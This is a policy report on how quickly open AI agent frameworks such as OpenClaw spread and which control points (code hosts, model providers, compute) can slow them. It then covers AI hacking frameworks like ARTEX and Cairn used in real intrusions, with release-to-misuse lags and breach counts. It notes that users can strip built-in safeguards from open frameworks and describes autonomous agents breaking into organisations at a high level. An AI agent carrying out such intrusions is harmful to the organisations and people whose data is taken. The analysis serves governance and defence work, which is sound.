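# How quickly open AI agent frameworks spread, and which control points can slow them

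## What is an agent framework, and where could its spread be controlled?

An agent framework is software that lets an AI model pursue a goal. It gives the model instructions, carries out the actions the model proposes, and keeps the process going for minutes or hours with little human supervision. Most of these models are large language models, which on their own take in text and produce more text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that such a model becomes an agent only once other software gives it, at minimum, a memory that lasts from one call to the next and tools to act with. Much of that software is free to download. It is mostly used for ordinary tasks, such as fixing code or gathering sources for an essay, but similar software can also guide a model through the steps of breaking into a computer network. This raises the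 questions of how quickly such abilities reach people who would not otherwise have them, and whether anyone along the supply chain can slow their spread.

The terms "framework" and "harness" have no settled definitions. Engineers often describe an agent as a model plus a "harness", and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts all code and configuration outside the model as harness. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) reserves "framework" for software that composes several agents and places the harness one layer below, but acknowledges that many frameworks contain a small harness of their own. People who download an agent normally get both layers, so "agent framework" covers both here.

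### The parts of an agent and its loop

A working agent needs a model, a framework, tools, and a computer to run them on. The model proposes the next step. Under de Macedo's definition of a harness, the framework must provide an interface to tools and a loop that alternates between reasoning, acting and observing. It must also select what information the model receives at each step and have at least one control that works regardless of the model's output, such as a cap on the number of actions. Tools are ordinary programs, like a web search or a file editor.

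An agent usually relies on two computers. The framework runs on the user's own machine and can need very little computing power. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 31 agent projects from one family, a few of them for older phones or for tiny chips like those in household devices. The model needs much more computing power and mostly runs in a provider's data centre, which the framework reaches over the internet.

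Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a harmless request through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. With a little filling in, the loop runs as follows:

1. The user types the goal. The framework bundles it with standing instructions, a description of the user's machine and a list of available tools, and sends the bundle to the model.
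2. The model returns some reasoning and, if the task calls for one, a plan. Codex has a planning tool for recording the steps, which might be to read the README, read the code, draw the diagram and check it.
3. The model's next output is a tool call, a short structured request to run a particular command. In Bolin's example the command prints the contents of the README.
4. The framework runs the command on the user's machine, appends the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
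5. The model continues from the new text. Suppose the README already contains an outdated diagram. The model can then revise the plan, so as to replace the old diagram instead of adding a second one, and issue the next tool call.

The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call, in this case a note that the diagram is in place. In Bolin's example, the user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the loop starts again with everything so far still in the conversation. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so the framework also has to condense the history before it exceeds what the model can read at once.

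The model receives only text, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out in describing the same loop, and it never touches the file itself. The framework determines what that text contains, which gives it a good deal of influence over what a given model can do. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-software tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 2% in an open-source framework and 12% in a commercial one. In another test, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the hard tasks under AutoGPT, a general-purpose framework, and 21.5% under a framework written for those tasks. The first comparison did not equalise computing effort, so part of the sixfold gap may reflect a difference in spending. Still, a better framework can evidently make existing models more capable.

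Some safety measures sit in the framework too. A sandbox limits which files and networks the agent can reach, and permission rules set which actions need the user's approval. Gertler and colleagues also report that, in one of its own cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI found the models' measured tendency to compromise systems outside the exercise could fall more than a hundredfold under the production framework and instructions, compared with the research set-up. But anyone who runs a copy of an open-source framework can edit it, so built-in restraints should work much better against accidents and careless use than against someone who intends harm.

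### Open code, open weights and the choice of model

Open-source code and open weights are easily confused. Open-source code is a program whose instructions anyone may read, copy and change. If its author withdraws it, forks (independent copies of the project) remain available. Open weights are a model's parameters, the numbers set by training, released so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. A framework can be open source while the model behind it stays closed. Codex normally works this way, since OpenAI publishes the framework's code but keeps its best models on its own servers.

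Open weights also don't make everything about a model open. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the data, computing power and documentation behind a nominally open model can remain closed off. This makes the model harder to rebuild, but someone who wants to misuse it only has to run it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), written when the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, points out that running a finished model is vastly cheaper, so many more people can misuse one than can build one.

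The provider of a hosted model, which people use through the provider's servers, can watch the traffic, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. The provider's control over agents is limited, however, because many frameworks let users switch models by changing a setting. Bolin notes that Codex can send its requests to any server that follows the same technical interface. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar layer in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, which accepts models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as well as models on the user's own machine.

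The logic can be put in one line. A user needs every part of an agent, but any one supplier of each part will do:

T = max( min F, min M, min C )

Here F, M and C are the dates when the user can first get a framework, a model and computing power from each possible supplier, and T is the date when the user has a working agent. A hosted model meets most of the user's need for both a model and computing power. To stop this user, a control has to close every source of at least one of these three parts, because a user who loses one source can switch to another.

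How much that hinders the user depends on the alternatives. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the release of AI systems that have both harmful and protective uses, and assumes that each route to an adequate model opens at random, at a constant rate. The average wait for the first route to open is then one divided by the sum of the rates. In a hypothetical case where three routes each open at a rate of once a year, the average wait is four months, and closing one route raises it to six months. This calculation assumes that the routes are independent, so it would badly understate the effect of a law that bound all the providers at once.

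On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate plans with OpenClaw. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported that some users faced costs 10 to 50 times higher, and that the framework also worked with models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that by mid-May Anthropic had restored the access under a separate credit meter, while OpenAI was offering new business customers two months of free Codex use. This was a small commercial dispute in which Anthropic aimed to contain costs, not prevent harm, so it doesn't test a safety control. But it shows that a single provider can make a framework much more expensive to use overnight, and that a rival may welcome the provider's customers.

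Intervening at the model could still work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that only nine explicitly let users choose among model providers. Seven had an open-source framework. Nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which belong to three companies. The index leaves out development frameworks that need engineering skill to set up, so it probably understates how much choice a technically able user has. But *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) observes that people who run open-source coding agents must pay several times the cost of a direct subscription to use the best models. If the leading providers together refused to serve users of open frameworks, those users would have to fall back on weaker models, which may or may not be good enough depending on the task.

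### Four stages of diffusion

Diffusion lag is the time between an ability's first appearance and its use by a given group. It has long interested AI policy researchers because defences can be built during that time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) called the period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors "crucial" for that reason, and warned that publishing an advanced model's parameters spreads its capabilities immediately and irreversibly.

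"Immediately" is true of availability. Use takes longer, and public discussion of new tools often slides between four different stages:

- A tool is available to a group when its members could obtain it if they tried.
- It is installed when they have a running copy.
- Competent use begins when they can reliably get results from it, including results they could not have reached alone.
- Harmful use begins when somebody employs it against a victim.

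Each stage needs different evidence. A publication date shows when a tool became available. Download counts and internet scans for running copies are imperfect evidence of installation, since one person may download a tool ten times and scanners cannot reach many copies. Evidence of competence comes from trials with real users or a record of completed tasks. Evidence of harm requires an incident that investigators can tie to the tool. A large number at one stage does not imply a large number at the next, and an attack by a skilled criminal group is weak evidence of what novices can do with the same software.

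The gaps between the stages can be long. AI coding assistants took between one and four years after release to become widely adopted by software developers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and medical AI systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years before wide deployment. Much of the medical delay comes from regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training, but criminals skip the approvals. An agent framework may also shorten the step from installation to competence, since the model supplies some of the skill the user lacks. How much non-expert users can do depends on how far the model makes up for that lack, which is an empirical question.

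### Control points and the test of whether one holds

A control point is a place in the supply of a technology where a few actors can refuse, delay, monitor or withdraw access. Kraakman (1986) explored a similar idea in law in *Gatekeepers*, which asked when parties who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries should be liable for misconduct they might be able to prevent, such as the accountants of a fraudulent company. For agent frameworks, the possible control points are the distribution platforms that host code, the developers who release model weights or sell hosted access, and the suppliers of computing power.

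*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the fullest account of what makes a control point workable. It lists four properties: outsiders can detect the resource, its holders can exclude others from it, it can be measured, and few firms supply it. Advanced computing power rates high on all four. Algorithms rate low on detection and exclusion, because a published idea can be copied with almost no effort, even after the original is gone. Trained models are mixed. Their supply is highly concentrated, but they are hard to detect and their holders can only partly exclude others.

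That comparison concerns the making of advanced AI, which takes thousands of chips in one place. The same work concedes that a single copy of a finished model can run on relatively little hardware, where it is extremely hard to find. For the spread of agents it helps to recast the properties as few suppliers, costly copying, visible use and revocable access. On paper the candidates then look like this, with models split in two because published weights and hosted access behave so differently:

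| Control point | Few suppliers | Costly copying | Visible use | Revocable access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution platforms | A few large code hosts, many small ones | No | Downloads only | The original listing, not existing copies |
| Open-weight models | Moderately few developers | No, after release | No | No |
| Hosted models | Few at the frontier | Yes, unless the weights leak | Yes, to the provider | Yes |
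| Computing power | Very few makers of advanced chips | Yes | Large clusters, not single machines | Rented machines, hardly ever owned ones |

These are expectations, and the record may not support them. In this report, a control holds if it prevents or measurably delays use by a stated group of people. Requiring it to stop everyone permanently would be less useful, because probably no control on software could do that. For example, removing a program from a website holds if it delays novices by a year, even if it delays experts by only a day, but it does not hold if the same people are still using forks of the program a week later.

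The stated group matters because some people can find a substitute much faster than others. Commey illustrates this by assuming that states and well-funded criminal groups find a substitute for a restricted model at a rate of 0.95 a year, ordinary defenders at 0.70, and opportunists with no other route at close to zero. Commey chose these rates to explore the mathematical model. At these rates, about 61% of the well-funded attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after one year, but almost none of the opportunists would.

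Measuring the delay a control causes is harder than defining it, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the control. Clean comparisons are rare. Most of the evidence comes from before-and-after counts or from similar tools under different restrictions, so it deserves less weight.

### Dual use

A technology is dual-use when the same features serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Security software is a standard example. Companies pay for penetration testing, in which testers break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester's program may do exactly what a criminal's would, but with the owner's permission, which the program cannot verify. AI hacking frameworks, meaning agent frameworks built for breaking into computer systems, have the same problem. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) calls them "agentic offensive frameworks"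 and describes attackers' use of ARTEX and similar penetration-testing frameworks.

Platforms are reluctant to restrict dual-use code because it also has legitimate uses. GitHub, a leading host of open-source code, set out to welcome dual-use security research in its *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). Under its current rules, GitHub forbids direct support for unlawful attacks but restricts dual-use content only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. These restrictions are temporary where feasible and are not meant to remove copies permanently.

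This reluctance has a respectable argument behind it. In Commey's model, restriction gives well-resourced attackers an access advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. At the rates above, they find one about four and a half months earlier on average. The argument is weaker where the main danger comes from opportunists, who would gain new capabilities from open release. A control on a dual-use tool can therefore block the people it targets and still do more harm than good, if it also keeps the tool from enough people who would have used it for protection.

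## How fast have general-purpose agent frameworks spread?

AutoGPT, which appeared in March 2023, was the first agent framework to attract mass attention. In April, demonstrations spread on social media in which it seemed to do research, write code and plan trips by itself. GitHub users gave it 111,967 stars that month (a star is a public bookmark that any account holder can add with a click). Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026) report in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* that AutoGPT tended to get stuck in loops that used up its users' paid access to models, and that its growth fell sharply within a few months.

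OpenClaw started more quietly and grew much larger. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project and made the first commit, or recorded change to the code, on 25 November 2025. Willison (2026) reported 196,000 stars by 15 February 2026, and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reported about 388,000 by 26 August. OpenClaw therefore gained roughly 2,400 stars a day over the first 82 days and 1,000 a day over the next 192.

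Both averages hide most of what happened. Li and colleagues, whose ASTELD study includes a history of OpenClaw, show an almost flat line until 29 January 2026, when the project took its current name and gained 60,000 stars in four days. Their milestones and the other two counts together give this record:

| Date in 2026 | Stars | New stars a day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 60,000 | 15,000 (since 29 January) |
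| 15 February | 196,000 | 10,500 |
| 3 March | 250,829 | 3,400 |
| 24 March | 335,000 | 4,000 |
| Late April | 360,000 | 700 |
| 26 August | 388,000 | 230 |

OpenClaw gained half of its August total of GitHub stars within 17 days of its breakthrough. This was a record, though some of the comparisons behind it are unfair. Li and colleagues compare OpenClaw with the Linux kernel, which they say gained 218,000 stars over 30 years, but GitHub only opened in 2008. They also say AutoGPT took about six months to reach 100,000 stars, whereas monthly data from Zhang and colleagues show it took less than two. OpenClaw had about 224,000 stars by 24 February, so it gained roughly twice as many in its first viral month as AutoGPT did.

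### The S-curve and the Bass model

The total number of people who have adopted a new product often traces an S-curve. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens when few interested people are left. The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a simple model of this in 1969:

dN/dt = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

N is the number of people who have adopted the product so far, and dN/dt is the rate at which people adopt it. M is the number who will ever adopt it, so M − N is the number who have yet to adopt it. The coefficient p measures outside influences such as news coverage and advertising. The coefficient q measures imitation, which grows with N/M, the share of eventual adopters who already have the product.

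Suppose M is 400,000, p is 0.001 a day and q is 0.1 a day. About 400 people adopt on the first day. By the time half have adopted, imitation has raised the rate to about 10,200 a day. The rate then falls, because the number of people left to adopt shrinks faster than imitation grows. The rate peaks after ln(q/p)/(p + q) days, or about day 46.

A single Bass curve fits OpenClaw's star count badly, although the overall shape resembles an S-curve. Under the model, the fraction of remaining people who adopt each day should rise as the number of adopters, N, grows. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), a machine-written summary of a blog post, gives just over 390,000 stars at the start of October, so 400,000 is a reasonable guess for M, the eventual total. On that assumption, the daily fraction was about 4% in early February, 2% in late February, 4% again in March and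 1% from late April to August. The March rebound coincided with a boom in China, so the record probably combines two waves in populations that heard about OpenClaw at different times. Early forecasting would have been hard, because no one could have inferred M or the second wave from the February numbers.

### From attention to use

Zhang and colleagues studied 15 open-source frameworks, including AutoGPT but not OpenClaw, from each project's creation to March 2026. Their data cover 808,042 stars, 73,997 proposed code changes, 86,241 commits and 987,330 user profiles. They measured three stages: awareness by the number of stars, adoption by the number of people who contributed code, and retention by the share of early contributors who contributed again within a year.

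Awareness most commonly followed an S-curve, and by month 24 most projects were growing at less than half their initial rate. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, was an exception, gaining a steady 3,000 or so stars a month for 41 months. Another was Langflow, which lets people assemble agents on a visual canvas. It ranked tenth six months after launch and second by month 30.

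Stars were a poor guide to the later stages. AutoGPT had 182,405 stars but only 1,716 contributors, or 9.4 per 1,000 stars (the paper's abstract gives a figure below 9). LangChain had 41.2 per 1,000, and the much less famous Pydantic AI had 42.3. AutoGPT also kept few of its early contributors. About 30% had returned after a month and fewer than 35% after a year, compared with around 45% for LangChain. Microsoft's Agent Framework had the highest retention, at 69%, but over half of its early contributors showed signs of working for Microsoft, so that figure partly reflects paid work.

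Some stars may not represent genuine interest. Zhang and colleagues flagged any star that met two of three conditions: the account was new, its profile was empty, and the project received at least 50 stars in that hour. They flagged 16.8% of AutoGPT's stars and 27.7% of Langflow's. They treat the result as a sign of unusual activity, not proof of fraud. That caution seems right, because a newcomer who joins GitHub because of a viral tool, leaves the profile blank and stars the tool that day looks much like a bot. The test may be least reliable for these newcomers, whose arrival matters most here.

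Contributor counts, by contrast, miss people who use a framework every day without changing its code. Contributors are programmers, and their accounts have a median age of 8.3 years. Langflow had only 4.8 contributors per 1,000 stars, which Zhang and colleagues read as weak engagement. Yet Censys (2026), a company that scans the internet for reachable machines, found that the number of exposed copies of Langflow grew 169% in nine months. A low ratio might mean that a tool is hyped but little used, or that many of its users are not programmers. Zhang and colleagues also chose projects that were still prominent in 2026, so their sample leaves out those that had faded by then.

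### How many people use OpenClaw?

Nobody knows how fast general-purpose agent frameworks have spread. OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines, with no central server between user and agent (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026, *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*). Any figure for its monthly users must therefore be an indirect estimate, and published estimates differ almost sevenfold. Li and colleagues give more than 3 million for April 2026, while Fang (2026), in *China's OpenClaw craze*, reported 20 million on 1 April.

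Download counts are hard to interpret. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) equates 4.7 million downloads in one week with 4.7 million people, but many of those downloads may have been repeats. Li and colleagues report 34.5 million monthly downloads for LangGraph, a framework for professional developers with less than a tenth of OpenClaw's stars. Counts of registered agents are even harder to interpret. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January, claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours, but security researchers traced them to about 17,000 human owners.

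Internet scans count exposed consoles, which are control pages that anyone online can reach. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) recorded a rise from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week, ending on 31 January. Censys searched page titles for the project's two earlier names, so it may have missed copies that already used the new one. In early February the security firm SecurityScorecard found 28,663 internet addresses with exposed consoles, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Another news story, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, reported a count from the same firm that was almost five times as high.

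Whether exposure rose or fell after February depends on which of the two February figures is used as the baseline. CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, found 63,070 live instances in Censys data on 31 March and described this as a 53% fall from the peak of 135,000. But 63,070 is more than double the other figure, 28,663 addresses. Neither comparison is like for like, because one address can host several instances and the counts come from different companies' scanners.

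Two counts from the same scanner, Censys, differ even more. In late March Etay Maor of the security firm Cato Networks searched Censys and found almost 500,000 instances, up from 230,000 a week earlier, according to Claw Times (2026). CyberDesserts had counted only machines that matched OpenClaw's technical fingerprint and had responded within the previous day or so. A looser search can pick up old records and unrelated services, which seems a likelier explanation for Maor's figure than a real doubling, because the growth in stars was slowing at the time. By the summer, Censys counted about 294,000 addresses exposing any of 43 AI tools. If OpenClaw is among the 43, Maor's March figure looks too high.

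Even a perfect scan would miss people who follow the advice in OpenClaw's documentation not to put the console on the public internet. It would also count copies that their owners have abandoned on rented servers. The figure of 63,070 is best treated as a rough minimum for the number of copies running on one day.

### What brought in ordinary users

Most earlier frameworks required some programming. OpenClaw's users could instead send it instructions through chat apps they already had, such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and Li and colleagues credit it with making autonomous agents accessible to non-technical people for the first time. Users could also install "skills", shared add-ons for particular tasks. The project's registry grew from about 5,700 skills in early February to over 40,000 by April, though some were malicious. A few newcomers also improved the program itself. One maintainer told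 GitHub that "a good proportion" of the accepted first-time contributions came from non-developers, who had used an agent to write the change.

Setup was the main obstacle to adopting OpenClaw. A single command installs it, but the user still has to connect it to a model and a chat app and decide what it may access. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, warned that "most non-techies should not install this", Enterprise Security Tech reported.

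Hosted versions remove this obstacle because the provider runs the framework as well as the model. In February the website AI.com advertised one that needed no technical skills, although Willison noted that visitors could only reserve a name. Tencent and other Chinese companies followed in March with their own adaptations. On 8 September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent available as an app and through WhatsApp, and acknowledged that it was heavily inspired by OpenClaw. ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026) put its daily users at over 250,000. The 500,000 users Muse gained in a week are about equal to the highest count of OpenClaw instances after four months. Meta can cut off Muse's users, whereas Steinberger cannot stop someone from running their own copy of OpenClaw.

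The time agents took to spread depends heavily on which framework it is measured from. Almost three years passed between AutoGPT's release and OpenClaw's breakthrough, although free agent software was available throughout. The main obstacle was probably that early agents did not work well enough. AutoGPT came out before safeguards against endless loops became standard, and the models of 2023 were much weaker. About three and a half months after OpenClaw's first commit, members of the public were queuing for help to install it, and Meta's hosted imitation arrived six months after that. Once an agent is useful and easy to operate, the remaining delay before it spreads can be short.

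### The boom in China and what followed

Those queues formed in China, where people called using OpenClaw "raising lobsters". *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) described nearly 1,000 people, including students and retirees, lining up at Tencent to have it installed. Web traffic from China rose 1,436% in a month, according to Li and colleagues, and local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi subsidised companies that built on the framework. CFR's *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine* (2026) attributes the speed of adoption partly to fierce competition among Chinese platforms and a public at ease with technology.

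Chinese officials reacted while OpenClaw adoption was still growing. On 10 March, China's computer emergency agency warned that OpenClaw's weak default settings could let attackers take full control of a machine, as Liao and Chen (2026) reported in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*. The next day, Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing it on office devices. Some had to report copies already installed so they could be checked and possibly removed. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* adds that the industry ministry issued guidelines through its vulnerability database and that the central bank issued a separate warning.

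These measures had no obvious effect on adoption by the wider public. OpenClaw kept gaining about 4,000 stars a day until 24 March, and a week later roughly half of the 63,070 exposed instances were hosted on Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu clouds. The notices applied to state offices, while the scans mostly captured rented cloud machines, so it is unknown whether the people covered by the restrictions complied.

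The cost and difficulty of using OpenClaw seem to have done more to end the craze. Taipei Times (2026) reported that by early April the people who had charged to install OpenClaw were charging to remove it or to recover files it had deleted. In September, Capelouto (2026) reported in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* that a Chinese technology outlet had called OpenClaw a "relic of the past", mainly because it was hard to set up and expensive to run. By then the United States had more running copies than China.

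Chinese use of agents in general kept growing, increasingly through company products such as Doubao Work, QwenWork and Kimi Work. The Express Tribune's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026), a story from the state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey showing that the share of Chinese enterprises using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. It also describes an employee of the dairy company Mengniu who had farming knowledge but no programming background, and who used Tencent's hosted WorkBuddy to build a diagnostic tool for sick cattle. Mengniu says the tool cut assessment time per case at one farm from about a day and a half to two hours. Many companies may still be at an earlier stage. In a global KPMG survey cited in the same story, 88% of organisations were building agents into their systems, but only 24% reported a return on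 investment across several uses of AI.

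## How soon after release were AI hacking frameworks used in attacks?

ARTEX, the AI hacking framework with the clearest history, probably went from publication to malicious use in about a month or less. A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in the summer of 2026, saying it was for authorised security testing. Attackers were using it by August, according to an FBI alert of 13 November reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). ARTEX must have been little known by then, so a tool evidently doesn't need a large following before it does harm. The FBI estimates that ARTEX gained 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub stars in ten weeks, while OpenClaw had about 388,000 by late August.

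### Release, misuse and warning dates

ARTEX was probably released in July, perhaps right at the end of the month. The FBI and Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by a security research team that has analysed the tool, both give July. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) gives August, but it is a news story about the FBI's alert and offers no source for the different month. Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October, so if the FBI counted its ten weeks up to the withdrawal, the release was around 30 July.

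| Framework | Public release | First known misuse | First official warning | Lag from release to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | July 2026, probably late July | August 2026 | 13 November 2026 (FBI) | Two days to a month, if released on 30 July |
| Cairn | By August 2026 | August 2026 | Late November 2026 (Italy and Switzerland) | Unknown |
| CyberStrikeAI | By September 2026 | By November 2026 | Late November 2026 (Italy and Switzerland) | Unknown |
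| PentAGI | By November 2026 | No dated case | Late November 2026 (Italy and Switzerland) | Unknown |

If only the months are certain, ARTEX's lag could be anything from one day to two months. The lag can't be calculated for the other three tools because the release column gives only a date by which each was already public.

The lag between release and use in attacks may have been much longer for CyberStrikeAI than for ARTEX. The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the project had over 7,400 stars and 1,300 forks before ThreatBook withdrew it in November. A following of that size suggests it had been public for some time, although OpenClaw once gained more stars than that in a day. Attackers may also have first misused CyberStrikeAI well before November, when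 the security company Kaspersky described its use against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America.

PentAGI is the only one of these frameworks with no dated attack tied to it, though the Italian and Swiss warnings mention it among the tools behind recent attacks. Cisco Talos found more than 700 copies that anyone on the internet could reach, some of which presumably belong to legitimate testers.

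These four tools aren't a random sample, because most became well known through misuse. A framework that attackers ignored would not be on the list. ARTEX is therefore better evidence of how quickly misuse can begin than of how quickly it usually begins.

Official warnings came months after the first known misuse. The FBI published its alert 74 to 104 days after the first known misuse of ARTEX, depending on when in August that began, and five weeks after Autumn-27 withdrew the code. The EU's computer emergency team, CERT-EU, also issued an alert in November, according to Lazzaroni (2026), in *ARTEX*. The Italian and Swiss warnings about Cairn came about three to four months after its first known misuse. Private companies were faster, with the security firm CrowdStrike describing ARTEX attacks on 7 October and Microsoft doing so on 21 October. South Korean authorities had also opened investigations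 by early October, but investigations into particular breaches don't show other organisations what to look for.

### What the software does and what people still do

An ARTEX user supplies a target and an objective. According to Cisco Talos, a planning agent then breaks the objective into tasks, which other agents carry out with existing security tools, recording what they find in a shared store. If one approach fails, the agents can try another. Cairn is closer to the basic agent loop, with a model choosing one action at a time. Its runs lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours (Zorz, 2026, *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*).

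Many individual steps in these attacks can fairly be called autonomous, but whole campaigns are much less so. People still choose the victims, decide what counts as success and can stop a run. They sometimes also do a good deal of preparation. One Cairn task, aimed at a semiconductor equipment supplier, came with network details and shared passwords that somebody had gathered beforehand. Cisco Talos also found ARTEX running alongside other attack software, which its users had to select and add. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a human operator directing a hierarchy of agents in the largest ARTEX campaign on record.

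These agents mostly exploit old weaknesses. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) that the tools had not found new types of vulnerability and were doing what human hackers do, only faster and against more targets. Researchers at Unit 42, the threat research arm of Palo Alto Networks, similarly concluded that Cairn raised the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity.

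That can still matter a lot, because an attacker's working hours used to limit how many organisations they could attack at once, and the agents relax that limit. Microsoft saw several cases in which attackers using ARTEX gained privileged access, meaning powers like an administrator's, less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

### Attempts and breaches in the main campaigns

The most-quoted numbers from these campaigns often count attempts, which can exceed confirmed breaches by a factor of twenty or more.

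| Campaign and tool | Dates in 2026 | Likely user | Attempts | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean finance (ARTEX) | Late September to early October | Criminal, unidentified | No count | Several institutions, with about 67,000 people's data taken |
| Storm-0940, including ConnectWise (ARTEX) | From September | Chinese state-aligned group | Sign-ins to over 2,250 ConnectWise customer tenants | "Many organizations", with no count |
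| Vapor Panda (ARTEX) | 11 days from 17 October | China-linked espionage group | Over 200 organisations | At least nine organisations |
| Cairn operations | August and September | Probably China-linked espionage | 25 operations against at least 19 organisations | Ten organisations |

Harm to the public is clearest in the South Korean case. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reported that the attacker had stolen data, though the full extent of the breaches was still unconfirmed at the time. The FBI later put the number of people affected at about 67,000. The breached systems included a loan inquiry service for brokers and a work-support app for bank employees, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). Both are the kind of peripheral system that the FBI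 considers ARTEX especially good at finding.

A count of attempted break-ins can be misleading if readers take it as a count of successful ones. In October, attackers used stolen credentials from a ConnectWise service to try to get into customers' systems. ConnectWise sells software for managing other companies' IT, and the service backs up customers' Microsoft and Google data. The attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, or separate customer environments, according to the FBI, but its alert doesn't give the number they entered.

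Most of the attempts in the same incident appear to have been wasted, judging by Microsoft's figures. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute and more than 111,000 failed attempts on 11 October. At that rate 111,000 attempts would take only 38 minutes, so the attackers can't have kept it up all day. Nearly 98% of the activity ended in a lockout response, which means the agents mostly kept trying accounts that were already locked. The incident was still serious enough for ConnectWise to shut down several services.

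Microsoft attributes the attack to a group it calls Storm-0940, which it says has been breaching government, defence, finance and energy organisations since September. It also says most of the group's attempts failed.

Vapor Panda's campaign was probably the fastest. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes attacks on several high-value targets, and summaries of its findings say that over 200 organisations in at least 14 countries were targeted within 11 days. Sources differ on how many attacks succeeded. *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) says CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations. *ARTEX* (Cornelißen, 2026) also gives nine, and adds at least 12 others where the agents guessed passwords or scanned for credentials. But *China-backed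 threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) puts the number of compromised targets at 140.

The two counts imply very different success rates, under 5% for nine breaches and up to 70% for 140. They may be based on different definitions of a compromise, since an attacker can obtain a working password or some exposed data without going further. Nine is the safer minimum. Even those nine breaches were valuable for espionage. CrowdStrike reported extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and a compromised interior ministry in the Middle East.

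The Cairn attackers targeted fewer organisations. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) covers 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and the attackers gained access or retrieved data at ten of them. Seven of the targets were in semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, four in human rights and civil society, and three in defence or defence policy. Unit 42 could not link every operation to a particular target, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026).

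Cairn's apparent success rate is about twelve times Vapor Panda's, if Vapor Panda breached only nine organisations, but this is poor evidence that Cairn is the better tool. Cairn's users may have chosen easier targets or prepared more carefully. Unit 42 also counted any retrieval of data, whereas the figure of nine covers only confirmed activity after a break-in. At a US teachers' union, Cairn's log recorded access to more than a million member records. An agent can be wrong about what it has achieved, so a count from the union would be stronger evidence.

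### Spies and criminals

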